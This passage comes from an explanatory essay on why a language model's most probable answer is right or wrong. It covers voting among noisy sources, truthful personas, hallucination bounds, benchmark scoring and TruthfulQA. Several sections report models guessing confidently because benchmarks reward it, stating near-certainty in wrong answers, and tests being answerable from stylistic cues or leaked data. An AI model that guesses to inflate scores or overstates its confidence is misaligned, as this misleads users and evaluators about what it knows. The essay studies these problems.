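| 0.5 | 50% | 22% | 66% |
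| 0.25 | 94% | 10% | 90% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At temperature 1 the model is right equally often in both cases, so its accuracy there can't be used to tell them apart. With the misconception, lowering the temperature to 0.5 even looks like a slight improvement, because the less likely errors fade before the correct answer does. Below that, the misconception replaces all other answers, including the correct one.

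### Outperforming one's sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether a model that learns only by imitation can outperform every person it imitates. If it samples at temperature 1, and all the people write equally often about every question, it can't. Let $f_i(y\mid x)$ be the probability that source $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. With unlimited data, the model that minimises cross-entropy is the average of the $k$ sources, $\bar f$. A model's expected score $R$ is a weighted sum of its answer probabilities, so the average model gets the average score:

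$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i).$$

Three sources that get 50%, 60% and 70% of questions right produce a model that gets 60% right.

Near temperature zero, the model always gives the answer with the highest average probability, and the inequality does not limit how good that answer is. Zhang and colleagues prove that if always choosing that answer beats the best source, sampling at any low enough temperature does too.

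The most probable answer can be correct even when a model learns from a single source that is usually wrong. Suppose a writer knows every answer but, nine times out of ten, picks at random from ten options. She gives the right answer 19% of the time and each wrong answer 9% of the time. A model that copies her is also right 19% of the time at temperature 1. At a temperature near zero, it is almost always right, because it picks her most common answer.

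Specialists can produce the same effect. Suppose 100 people each know a different subject and guess among 50 options on all the others. On any question, the correct option gets about 3% of the answers and each wrong one about 2%. With unlimited data, that one-point lead is enough to make the correct option the most probable answer. With only 1,000 passages on the question, the expected counts are about 30 for the correct option and 20 for each of the others, so one of the 49 wrong options will often come out ahead by chance.

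To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on the written moves of chess games from the website Lichess. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers rated each model by playing it against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

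Stockfish can also estimate a player's chance of winning after each move. For the model with the 1000 limit, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly make reasonable moves and occasionally blunder in different ways, so a vote among them removes the blunders.

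To explain why the third model did not improve on its players, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player is not just a careless 2000-rated one. In positions common enough to compare, the players' moves varied most in the data with the 1000 limit and least in the data with the 1500 limit. Three datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, and the comparison leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely recur. But the result makes sense if better players share their remaining mistakes, because a vote will not find a plan that hardly any of the voters can see. Zhang and colleagues also say that their results are no evidence of new solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

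*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used simulated sources to control who made which error, which wasn't possible with the chess games. The researchers took a network of facts based on the public database Wikidata and gave everything in it an invented name, so that a model couldn't have learned the facts beforehand. Each source had the correct answers for a random 20% of the facts and random wrong answers for the rest. The wrong answers were always of a plausible type, such as the wrong country when the answer was a country. The researchers then trained GPT-2 on paragraphs generated from the sources' answers. With 100 sources, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely token. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the sources' 20%.

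The correct answer is more likely to be the most common one when there are more sources. Suppose each source independently has a 20% chance of being right about a given fact. With five sources, there is a 33% chance that none is right. If exactly one is, the correct answer appears once, and so does each of the four errors unless some coincide. With 100 sources, about 20 agree on the correct answer while the other 80 scatter across different errors.

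### When right and wrong answers are equally common

Scattered errors can make a model seem to prefer the truth when it is only matching frequencies. Suppose half the solutions to a problem in the training data are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten different errors. A model that copies these frequencies assigns 50% probability to the correct solution and 5% to each error. A researcher who compares the correct solution with one error at a time will always find the correct one more probable, even though the errors together are equally probable.

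Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoided this by adding up the probabilities of all the errors. He trained small models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability, however many forms the error could take. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. When all the errors on a type of problem followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%. Comparing the correct solution with only the one random error that appeared in the corpus would have given 78%, making the model's preference for correct solutions look three times as large.

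Models of up to about 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, with 54% to 57% for the correct solution against random errors and 49% to 51% against a consistent rule. In the main experiment, models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth, though the measure reads too low for very small models. The result for consistent rules had one exception, which Krestnikov cannot fully explain. When a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct solution got more than half the probability.

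He first thought that models favour correct mathematics because it has a shorter description than a collection of errors, but withdrew that claim when better measurements didn't support it. Correct mathematics still has a modest advantage over errors that the model cannot predict from the problem. Scattered errors therefore help mostly because they split the vote among different wrong answers.

### People who write about what they know

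People who don't know a subject often share the same misconception, so their errors aren't always spread across many different answers. According to Abreu and colleagues, the truth can also become the most common answer because people tend to write more about subjects they understand.

Suppose one person in a group of ten is a cryptographer. She answers questions about encryption correctly 90% of the time. The other nine are right 30% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer. If everyone writes equally often, the correct answer appears in 36% of the passages ($0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.3$) and the wrong one in 64%. If the cryptographer writes half the passages about encryption, the correct answer appears in 60% of them. The two answers are equally common when she writes a third of the passages, or four and a half times as many as each of the others. Above that share, the correct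 answer is more common in the passages a language model learns from, even though most of the ten people would get it wrong.

When sources write mostly about what they know, a model can be more accurate than all of them, even at temperature 1. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% on the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text scores $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3=78\%$. The limit that Zhang and colleagues proved doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every source writes equally about every question.

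For two sources $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both in this way only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\bigr]>0,$$

where $r$ is a source's score on question $x$ and $g$ is its share of the text about that question. On average, the source that is better at a question must also write more about it. That is necessary but not sufficient. If $a$ is right 90% of the time on everything, $b$ is right 50% of the time, and $a$ writes 80% of the text, the condition holds, but the model scores 82% and $a$ alone scores 90%.

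The researchers divided the invented facts into 5,000 subjects and varied how closely the sources kept to subjects they knew. Even when each source knew only 1% of all the facts, a model trained on enough sources answered almost everything correctly, and accuracy rose as the sources wrote less about subjects they didn't know. But the sources kept to subjects they knew quite strictly in every version. Each source also appears to have had its own random errors, so the experiment doesn't show that writing mostly about familiar subjects overcomes a misconception that most people share.

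### Inferring the author from the context

A model can also give more weight to knowledgeable authors by inferring what kind of author wrote a text. CTRL did this with source labels, but most text has no label. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that truthful authors share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can then learn to recognise these authors as a group, which the researchers call a truthful persona.

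Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose a quarter of the writers in a corpus are careful and get 95% of disputed questions right, while the rest are careless and get 20% right. Every wrong answer is the same popular mistake. Without any clue about the writer, the correct answer has a probability of about 39% and the mistake 61%. Now suppose the text so far has answered three other disputed questions correctly. A careful writer does that 86% of the time and a careless one less than 1% of the time, so there is about a 97% chance that the writer is careful, and the correct answer to the next question has a probability of about 93%. If the text had got those three questions wrong, that probability would be only 20%. The correct answer can therefore be the most probable one in the right context, even if most of the corpus gets it wrong.

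The inference works only if being right on some questions goes with being right on others. Joshi and colleagues tested this in an artificial language of equations with several simulated authors. Every operation had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, some authors mostly used the true meanings of all the operations and others mostly used the false ones. A small model trained on these equations was then given equations from a new author who was right about three operations, and it predicted correct answers from that author on a fourth. In the other version, each author was right about a different set of operations. The training data still included plenty of correct answers for every operation, but the model predicted wrong answers from the new author on the fourth, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that operation.

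Joshi and colleagues found similar evidence in a real language model. They trained Alpaca, a chatbot from 2023, on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions about misconceptions, and tested it on the rest. The questions had little factual overlap, so the model probably did not learn the test answers from the training answers. The share of its answers rated truthful rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Training on untruthful answers lowered the automatic judge's figure to 10%. Training on the same number of ordinary quiz questions brought no gain, which suggests that the improvement did not come from general practice at answering questions.

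The model may have learned something narrower than truthfulness. The researchers acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, so "no" is often the right reply. On a separate set of questions about misconceptions, the score rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Still, the experiment shows that a small amount of training can change a model's answers on topics the training didn't cover. The arithmetic model may help explain this. Its hidden states contained both the true and the false result of an equation, whichever kind of author was writing, so further training might only need to change which result the model outputs.

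Naming the source in the prompt gives a model a more direct clue. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 models on pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, each with a made-up source. Most of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. But when the researchers showed the social media account's table twice, all 13 models switched to its version, although the second copy came from the same account and added no evidence.

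When Schuster and colleagues instead named two social media accounts above a single table, the models still favoured the government, so they were responding more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Writing out their reasoning might have helped the models, but they had to choose an answer without doing so. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy, similarly reports that no model consistently relied on the reliable source when sources in its prompt disagreed. When the Encyclopaedia Britannica contradicted Reddit, GPT-4o was less accurate if the Britannica text came first, while Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate.

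### Combining facts that no one source held

The correct answer can be the most probable one even when nobody has written it down. Suppose one writer mentions that the composer Ada Renn was born in Velm, and another that Velm is in Norland, but no passage in the training data gives Renn's country of birth. A model that has learned both facts, and has seen similar facts combined elsewhere, might still answer "Norland".

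Abreu and colleagues tested this with a model of 1 billion parameters. They gave it single facts from many sources, along with up to 80,000 worked examples that combined two facts covered by the same source. The test questions combined facts that no single source covered. The model recalled the separate facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names and relations occur together. Rewording the single facts in many ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step, such as "Renn was born in Velm", raised it to over 60%, because each step is then a question that some source has already answered.

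### The conditions together

Leaving aside answers that a model works out by combining facts, a base model's most probable answer is correct if the correct answer leads in the relevant text and the model has learned that it leads. A user sees that answer only if the program then selects it. Each of these conditions can fail, and so can the circumstances that help the truth to take the lead:

- The correct answer must be commoner than every single rival, though it needs no majority. A shared misconception with 35% beats a correct answer with 20%, even if 65% of writers reject the misconception.
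- Errors should scatter, which is more likely when writers work from different evidence. They don't scatter when a hundred websites copy one mistaken encyclopedia entry.
- People who know the answer should write a large share of the text about it. This fails when specialists find a question too silly to discuss and leave it to enthusiasts.
- There must be enough text for the lead to show and for the model to learn it. If only two passages mention a fact and one of them is wrong, there is no lead, and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models recall rare facts less reliably than common ones.
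- The prompt should resemble text by knowledgeable authors. A question in the style of a conspiracy forum makes the forum's answer more probable, and a prompt that repeats an unreliable claim can outweigh a better source.
- The program must choose the most probable answer, not just the most probable wording, which in the Harrow Bridge case named the wrong man.

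## Facts without a pattern, and why a well-calibrated predictor still errs

A base model trained only on true sentences would still write false ones, because no corpus contains every fact and some of the missing facts can't be worked out from the rest. A model can spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so training on a million other people's birthdays doesn't help it predict a stranger's. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since he was born in the autumn.

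Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of this work, explains them by comparing the task of writing valid text with the task of recognising it.

### The "Is it valid?" test

The theory splits the plausible texts a model might write into a set of valid texts $V$ and a set of errors $E$. It then sets up a test where the task is to label each item as valid or not. Half the items come from the same source as the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are picked at random from $E$.

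A language model can take this test with no further training, because it already gives every text a probability. The rule is to label a text valid if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ be the share of the test that this rule gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ the probability that the model writes an error. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

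The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in real writing.

The factor of 2 comes from the test's even mix of valid texts and errors. If the rule accepts an error as valid, that error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. If the rule instead rejects valid texts that make up 20% of real writing, it gets 10% of the test wrong. When $\delta$ is zero, the model also puts 20% of its probability on texts below the threshold. Valid texts account for little of that, because they are few compared with errors and each gets at most $1/|E|$, so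 nearly all of the 20% goes to errors.

In an invented example, writers mention the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a model has learned 800 of the dates. For the other 200 people it has only names, so it spreads 20% of its probability evenly over $200 \times 365 = 73{,}000$ statements. Each statement gets a probability of 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the rule rejects all of them, including the 200 true ones, and gets 10% of the test wrong. The bound puts the model's error rate at 19.7% or more, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

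### Why calibration causes the errors

This model could avoid every error by never mentioning the 200 people. But then it would give all its probability to people who get only 80% of the mentions in real writing, so $\delta$ would be 20% and the bound would fall to about zero. Its log-loss would also become infinite the first time one of the 200 appeared, because it had given that text zero probability. A model that always outputs "I don't know" or only repeats its training text also makes no errors, but it is a poor predictor of what people write.

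Smaller calibration gaps also raise the loss, so minimising cross-entropy pushes a model towards calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the loss when the probabilities of all texts above the threshold are scaled by a common factor, so training should push it close to zero. This pressure makes a base model good at predicting text, but it also leads the model to write about people whose details it never learned.

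When a fact follows no pattern, the most probable answer can be the best available guess and still almost certainly be wrong. Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday and has learned only that births are slightly more common in September. It gives 9 September a probability of 0.3% and every other date a bit less. Nobody with the same information could choose better, yet the guess is wrong 997 times in 1,000. The model is well calibrated, because the 0.3% matches how often the guess is right. But the user sees the date without that probability, stated as flatly as Einstein's birthday would be.

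### Facts seen once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate, from the training text alone, how much real writing concerns facts that a model never saw. For example, a birdwatcher might have 1,000 sightings, 200 of them of species she saw only once. If she removes one sighting at random, there is a 20% chance that its species is not among the other 999. So about 20% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that her next bird will be a species new to her.

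Kalai and Santosh Vempala first applied this estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The later work adds questions and the option of saying "I don't know". It assumes that:

- the training text contains no errors, and "I don't know" counts as valid;
- each question has one right answer, picked at random from a fixed set and unrelated to the answers to other questions;
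- each answer has only one wording;
- questions come up as often in use as in the training text.

Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $r$ the share of them that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data, and $k$ the number of wrong answers to each question. Whatever the training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; r - \frac{2}{k} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

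If 20% of the birthday statements in the corpus appear only once, a calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The guaranteed minimum is 18% with 100 million statements, but only 8% with one million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate very close to $r$, the share of statements that appear only once, so the bound can't be much higher. For national capitals, $r$ is practically zero because every capital appears many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

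The number of facts that appear only once in the corpus indicates how many others the corpus has missed entirely, and the unavoidable errors are about those missing facts. A model may well get a once-seen fact right, for example by memorising a birthday from a single obituary.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how once-seen facts affect hallucination by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The false share didn't reach 100% because miscalibration rose too.

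They then made models worse calibrated on purpose. While training a small network called T5-small on invented biographies, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each near the end. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, because the model concentrated on facts it had learned well. Without the repetition, its recall of facts when prompted would have kept improving slowly. The timing mattered in a way that the theory doesn't predict. Late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and only early repetition helped them, by 8% to 10%. So the experiments support the general relationship, but miscalibration is no dependable cure. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.)

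### Why guessing survives later training

A developer who wants a useful assistant has no reason to preserve these errors, and post-training could replace most of them with "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame their persistence on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday (1/365 of a point) scores better than abstaining.

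"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has graders score replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an unhelpful reply may score lower than a fair one containing factual errors.

Two OpenAI models show what this does to a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, they did as follows:

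| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, despite making nearly four times as many mistakes. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower before because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

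A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a mistake costs $L$ points, answering beats abstaining only when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Answering is therefore worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$ if the penalty for a wrong answer is $L = t/(1-t)$. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3 points. A model that is 80% confident then gains $0.8 - 0.2\times 3 = 0.2$ points on average by answering, and one that is 70% confident loses 0.2. Thresholds of 50% and 90% need penalties of 1 and 9 points.

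Exam boards and some hallucination researchers have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the question, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often scores better when the penalty is small, and one that abstains often scores better when it is large. A model that can read the penalty can do well in both cases by changing how often it abstains.

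In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With no rubric in the question, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the question stated the rubric, the method improved the score at every penalty, though at zero penalty it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

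### Measured calibration

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways, and the results differ. One way is to look at the probability the model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated on this measure and that its calibration was noticeably worse after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern on quiz questions.

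Calibration can also be measured from the confidence that a model states in words. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, reports this measure alongside accuracy. In 2025, when every reported score was below 30%, most models had calibration errors above 70%, because they stated near-certainty in answers that were mostly wrong. Kalai and colleagues warn against treating calibration error as a hallucination rate, because a model that got every answer wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

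The open-rubric experiment measured the models' confidence by whether they answered or abstained. All four abstained more often as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not nearly enough. Without the two-answer check, every model averaged below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have scored better by never answering. This means that each model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

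### How often current models abstain

Newer models do much better. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered right minus the percentage answered wrong, so refusals don't affect it. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% wrong. It declined or only partly answered the other 9% or so. So when it didn't give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more often than not.

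Other models have the lowest hallucination rates, which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't fully correct. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, score 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, scores 8%. A model that refused every question would score 0%, so a low rate is evidence of restraint but not of knowledge.

In late 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The company has since made the test harder by removing questions that most models could answer, so the rise from 13 to 67 probably understates the improvement.

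### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, as some writers have concluded it is. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would be a badly calibrated predictor of text, but an assistant doesn't need to predict text well. The bound also applies to post-trained models, but it allows them to make fewer errors if $\delta$ is larger.

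A model with a search engine can look up a birthday that its training text lacked. This removes many errors, but the model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing. Search also does little for mistakes not caused by missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives words as tokens, not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and found the one D.

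The once-seen bound doesn't easily explain why models invent references. A published paper usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page and other papers' bibliographies, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Yet models have been notorious for making them up. This is consistent with the bound, which sets only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Counting once-seen facts can therefore badly underestimate how often a model will be wrong.

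Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume users' questions resemble the training text, and say that error rates may be even higher when they don't. Error rates could also be lower if people mostly ask about famous people and places. The assumption that the training text is error-free is safer, because false statements in a real corpus would normally add errors.

The explanation of why guessing persists has weaker support than the theorem. Developers plausibly select models by accuracy, and the open-rubric experiment shows that a different score would favour a more cautious method. But the experiment didn't train a model under the new scoring, so it doesn't show how much less models would guess. Users also seldom state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. And real answers don't all fit into right, wrong or "I don't know". For example, "sometime in autumn"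 would have been a good reply about Kalai's birthday.

Many unknown facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. Under the 2023 assumptions, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and a model has practically no chance of producing a new truth. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They add a group of plausible candidates, such as untested chemical formulas, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true given the training data. A model can then expect to propose between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$ true candidates for every false one.

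Researchers trained models to propose materials with given properties and DNA changes with given effects, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' training data ended. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct proposals in both model families tested. So guessing, which makes a model unreliable about birthdays, can be useful where the data contains some pattern, if someone checks the guesses. If each proposal has a 10% to 20% chance of being right, the model will make four to nine false proposals for every true one on average.

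## When the correct answer is outnumbered in the training text

Suppose 550 of the 1,000 passages about the Harrow Bridge had named Tom Reed, the contractor, as its designer, and 450 had named Edith Marlow, who actually designed it. The most probable answer from a base model that matched this corpus would be wrong. A larger model that fitted the text more closely would give the same wrong answer, because the mistake is in the text.

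How a model could still reach the right answer depends on why that answer is outnumbered. It may compete with a popular misconception that experts reject, or with a claim that was true when people wrote most of the documents but no longer is. It may be the view of a minority of experts, or nobody may have written it down.

### Popular misconceptions

Many people believe that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. Doctors who reject this write about it in texts that look different from casual conversation. When the context resembles a medical reference work, a model can give the correct answer a high probability, even if the misconception is more common in the corpus as a whole. The model is more likely to repeat the misconception when nothing in the prompt indicates who is answering.

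Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built a test, *TruthfulQA*, from such questions. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is highly likely given the model's training text. Other errors happen because the model hasn't learned enough from that text. GPT-3 answered that 1241 × 123 is 14812 (it is 152,643) because it had failed to learn multiplication, and a model that fitted its training text better would make fewer such mistakes. But it should also produce more imitative falsehoods, so Lin and colleagues expected larger models, which fit that text better, to do worse on the test.

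TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The researchers tried an initial batch on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and discarded the questions it consistently got right. This left 437, and they wrote the other 380 without trying them on the model. An answer counted as true if it said nothing literally false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would have scored 100%. The researchers therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

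A person with internet access answered 250 of the questions, and 94% of the answers were true. The best result for a model was 58%, from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. With the default prompt, the four sizes of GPT-3 did as follows:

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
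| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The larger models were less truthful, as predicted. But the share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall, because much of the smallest model's truthfulness score came from uninformative answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, it answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest model answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The encouraging prompt raised the largest model's truthfulness score from 20% to 58%, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, so most of the gain also came from uninformative answers.

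Lin and colleagues had only indirect evidence that the false answers were imitative, because they did not count how often those answers appeared in the training text. When they changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions was not the problem. Rewording the original questions barely changed the scores. A separate family of models, which had not been used to select the questions, also got worse with size. Together these results are good evidence that many of the errors were imitative, though a subtler weakness in the models is harder to rule out.

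### Why larger models stopped doing worse

The decline with size did not last. In a later appendix, Lin and colleagues report that the largest models from three newer families improved with size on a multiple-choice version of the test. The improvement was so slow that a straight-line extrapolation gave InstructGPT, one of these families, a score of only 48% at $10^{20}$ parameters. Real progress was faster, as they had expected. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that by January 2025 the most capable models tended to have the highest scores, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level.

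Post-training explains only part of this. Chat models scored well above base models of similar general ability, but newer base models also seemed to improve with size, which counts against the simple prediction that a better fit to human text means more human misconceptions. Larger models may be better at inferring that a question about knuckles comes from the kind of page that debunks myths. Developers also choose their training text more carefully. Gopher, one of the models in the appendix, was trained on text filtered to favour high-quality scientific sources, and filtering can change which answer appears more often.

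Newer models may score well because they have seen the test. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) mentions evidence that TruthfulQA has leaked into training data. For May 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)* lists 81.9 for Qwen3-235B and 79.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These scores are hard to interpret even without leakage, because the human figure of 94% comes from written answers that people graded, while scores on the multiple-choice versions measure something else.

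In the original multiple-choice version, several of the wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so a test-taker could do well by picking the odd one out. Lin, Chua and Evans replaced that version with a new one that offers one right and one wrong answer per question. They found little sign that models had exploited the flaw, but recommended the new version in case future models did.

In the new version, too, an answer's wording can reveal whether it is correct. For *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers' wording, such as the number of negations, hedges and words. Without access to the questions, it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, partly because superstitions usually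 hold that something happens and the truth is usually that nothing does. Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 of the 790 and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%.

This flaw also affects truth probes. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on language models' internal representations of the TruthfulQA answers. They then tested them on 131 new pairs with the style reversed, so that the false answer contained the negations and hedges and the true one was a plain assertion. Five of the nine did worse than guessing. After training on the cleaned set, only two did. This strengthens the suspicion that a truth direction learned from TruthfulQA, like the one Armstrong and colleagues used, partly detects a sceptical tone. (The false sentences could be contorted, however. The instructions for generating them offered "Never do ostriches resist burying their heads" as a good example,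 and some of the errors may be due to that.)

*HalluLens* (2025) adds that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date. The test is also questionable evidence about outnumbered answers, because the correct answer to many of its questions may no longer be outnumbered in a recent corpus. Its misconceptions are famous, and many people write refutations of famous misconceptions. One of the test's sources is Wikipedia's list of them.

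Specialist misconceptions get much less debunking. *MRI-Eval* (2026) tests knowledge of MRI scanners and includes ten questions about misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 got all ten right, three other models got nine, and Llama 3.3 70B got eight. Ten questions are too few for firm conclusions, but the four models that made mistakes all missed the same question, as they would if they had learned the same misconception.

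### Outdated facts

An outdated fact differs from a misconception because the people who wrote it down were right at the time. Suppose a company had the same chief executive for ten years, and 900 articles name her. Her successor took over a year before the training text ends, and 100 articles name him. If the prompt doesn't indicate a date, a model that matches this corpus gives him a 10% probability. But nearly every article from the final year names him, so a model that can infer a recent date should give him nearly all the probability. Articles about the handover also help, because words like "former" and "succeeded" show who came first.

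Dates help less when people keep copying the old fact. Reference works used to give the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, as 1,622 metres. A survey in 2016 measured it at 1,611 metres, but more than eight years later some government websites still gave the old figure. In early 2025 a blogger tested several models on the mountain's height. GPT-3.5 gave the new height a probability of 75% and the old one 24%. GPT-4o gave the new height in 494 of 500 replies.

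GPT-4o still gave the old height a probability of 68% when the blogger began the prompt by mentioning a bank balance of $1,622. Gemini 1.5 Pro ignored the bank balance and explained that a newer survey had corrected the old figure. But when asked for a table of the Australian states and their highest points, it used the old figure. So a model can produce the new fact, and even identify it as newer, but still give the old one in a context where the old one is more common. One mountain is a small sample, and newer models have replaced all of these. The example also doesn't show what happens when the old fact is far more common, since the new height seems to be the more common answer to the direct question.

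### When most experts are wrong

In a scientific dispute, expert style doesn't help a model choose between answers, because both sides write that way. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. If a model had been trained on geology journals up to 1950, the most reputable sources in its training data would have given the wrong answer.

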